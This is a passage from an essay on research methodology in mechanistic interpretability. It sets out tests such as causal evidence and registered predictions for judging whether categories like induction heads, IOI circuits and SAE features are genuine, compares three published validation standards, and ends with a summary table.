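A score of 1 means the circuit has zero faithfulness on the other task, and a score of 0 means it does equally well on both. If a researcher mistook Rai and colleagues' merged circuit for an addition circuit, S would be (0.92 − 0.70) / 0.92 = 0.24, which is low enough to warn of the mistake. But their circuit for first-object questions scores about 0.7 when the "other task" is questions about the eighth object. That score is evidence of specificity if the two kinds of question belong to different categories, but a failure to generalize if they belong to the same one. A researcher who decides which is true after seeing the score can count any score as a success.

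### Test 5: What holds the cluster together

To satisfy a realist, researchers need evidence of why the properties shared by a cluster's members occur together. The best evidence comes from changing the supposed cause and checking whether the properties change too. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads by altering the model's architecture.

Scala and colleagues' evidence about neurons is more indirect. A model that used 25 genes explained 38 percent of the variation in electrical properties, and a model restricted to ion channel genes still explained 33 percent. Ion channels carry the currents that make a neuron fire, so a causal link is plausible, but the study measured only correlations. It also did not determine how much of the continuous variation is explained by genetic programs or by outside signals during development.

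*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment that comes close to showing literal homeostasis. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex maintain activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended, which suggests that each side could help restore the other.

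Hu and colleagues also explain why such experiments are easy to misread. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden change disrupts other regions, which can adapt given time. In language models, later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies across inputs. Ablating a head therefore measures both the head's contribution and the rest of the model's response.

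Followers of Slater would skip this test if a cluster is stable enough. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, argue that an account that leaves out causes cannot justify some of the inferences scientists make. They also argue that replacing mechanisms with causal networks brings back the dependence on human interests that Craver identified. If they are right, passing this test would support a kind's usefulness for induction but would not show that the kind is independent of human interests.

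### Test 6: A stated scope and registered predictions

A category with no stated limits is hard to refute, because its defender can say that each failed case was never meant to be included. Mechanistic Validity requires researchers to state the metric, the threshold and the dataset before they collect evidence. Otherwise, a claim cannot rise above the framework's lowest rating, "Proposed". The framework also warns against setting a threshold for one metric and then reporting a different one when the result falls short.

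Yang's study shows the value of setting a threshold in advance. Yang decided that types would count as having a shared organization if all three correlations between stimuli were at least 0.40 and differed by less than 0.25. The full data met this standard. To check that unequal samples had not inflated the results, Yang repeated the analysis with ten cells per type, and the correlations averaged 0.55, 0.46 and 0.33. Yang does not apply the standard to these figures, but because the paper states it, readers can see that 0.33 is too low and that the result depends on the sampling.

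Bugaud proposes a stricter procedure in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data and test it on models they had not examined. They would then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths and test the claim out of distribution.

For GPT-2's two groups of IOI prompts, a researcher could register the prediction that, on 500 prompts from new templates with the correct name second, the circuit for that name order will have a faithfulness of at least 0.8 and the circuit for the other order less than 0.6. The researcher could state the scope as English sentences that contain two names and repeat only one of them. Rai and colleagues' results of 0.85 and 0.52 suggest that this prediction has a fair chance of success, but it could easily fail.

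Registered predictions keep pluralists from choosing a purpose after the fact, and realists from moving to another level of description whenever a prediction fails.

### Three published standards

Mechanistic Validity, the framework quoted above, is the most detailed of the published standards. Its main pages, some of which date from May 2026, name no authors. Mechanistic Validity lists about 27 criteria, grouped under five questions about a claim:

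- **Construct:** Is the category well defined?
- **Measurement:** Are the instruments reliable?
- **Internal:** Does the component cause the behavior?
- **External:** Does the finding generalize?
- **Interpretive:** Does the evidence support the researcher's description of the mechanism?

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* rate induction heads as "Triangulated" because several independent kinds of evidence support them. The IOI circuit and successor heads are rated "Causally suggestive", and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features only "Proposed". The SAE case study says the strongest features deserve more credit, but warns that many may be properties of the dictionary rather than of the model.

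The ratings call for some caution. The case studies give an account of modular addition the top rating, "Validated", and present it as a model of full understanding, but the page on the five validity types says that no published paper has reached that level. The disagreement over clocks, pizzas, discs and tori also suggests that networks for modular addition are less well understood than the rating implies.

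Hu and colleagues propose a cycle of questions instead of a checklist. Researchers first treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They then ask whether the model uses the information they found, what role each part plays and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they look for what stays the same across random seeds and conditions, which may lead them to a different level of description. For example, they could move from individual SAE features, which vary between runs, to the regions of activation space those features occupy, which are more reproducible. This approach is good for discovery, but researchers need to test the new level on fresh data because they chose it for being stable on the old data.

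Joshi and colleagues start with the claim and want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they can perform and the set of explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no amount of that data will show whether a model represents them separately.

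For clusters, this means that if two groupings of the prompts fit all the evidence, researchers can justify only conclusions that hold under both. Joshi and colleagues add that the required precision depends on the task, much as a pluralist would say about categories. Steering a model may require only a region of activation space that contains a group of related concepts, while editing its knowledge requires the individual elements.

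They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. They blame the field's unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers and recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

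The three standards differ most when two methods find different circuits for the same task. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* list three possible reasons: one method is flawed, the methods detect different real properties, or the category is poorly defined. Joshi and colleagues would report every circuit that fits the evidence, and Hu and colleagues would look for something the circuits share. All three standards were written mainly for claims about single mechanisms, and none includes a procedure for deciding whether a new input belongs to a cluster.

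The tests also need checking on cases with known answers. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand had the expected properties, while circuits discovered in trained models had them to varying degrees. Researchers could do the same for clustering by building a model with a known number of mechanisms and checking whether their method recovers them.

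### How the main categories have fared

The table applies the six tests to the main categories of mechanism, with mouse neuron types for comparison. "Partly" means the evidence is mixed or indirect. SAE features pass test 4 because an SAE can be run on any new text and will leave most features inactive. This doesn't show that the features' labels are right. The hierarchical heads in the parentheses models only partly pass test 1, because general attention statistics predicted the models' rules about as well.

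| Category | 1. Baselines | 2. Stability | 3. New properties | 4. Rule for new cases | 5. Cause | 6. Registered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | passed | passed | passed | passed | partly | not faced |
| Disc and torus networks | not faced | passed | passed | partly | partly | not faced |
| GPT-2's name-order groups for IOI | not faced | passed | partly | passed | partly | not faced |
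| Models with hierarchical heads | partly | partly | passed | passed | not faced | not faced |
| Individual SAE features | partly | partly | partly | passed | not faced | not faced |
| Circle of weekday features | not faced | partly | passed | not faced | not faced | not faced |
| Prompt clusters from mixed tasks | passed | not faced | partly | not faced | not faced | not faced |
| Prompt clusters within one task | mostly failed | not faced | mostly failed | not faced | not faced | not faced |
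| Mouse neuron types | passed | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
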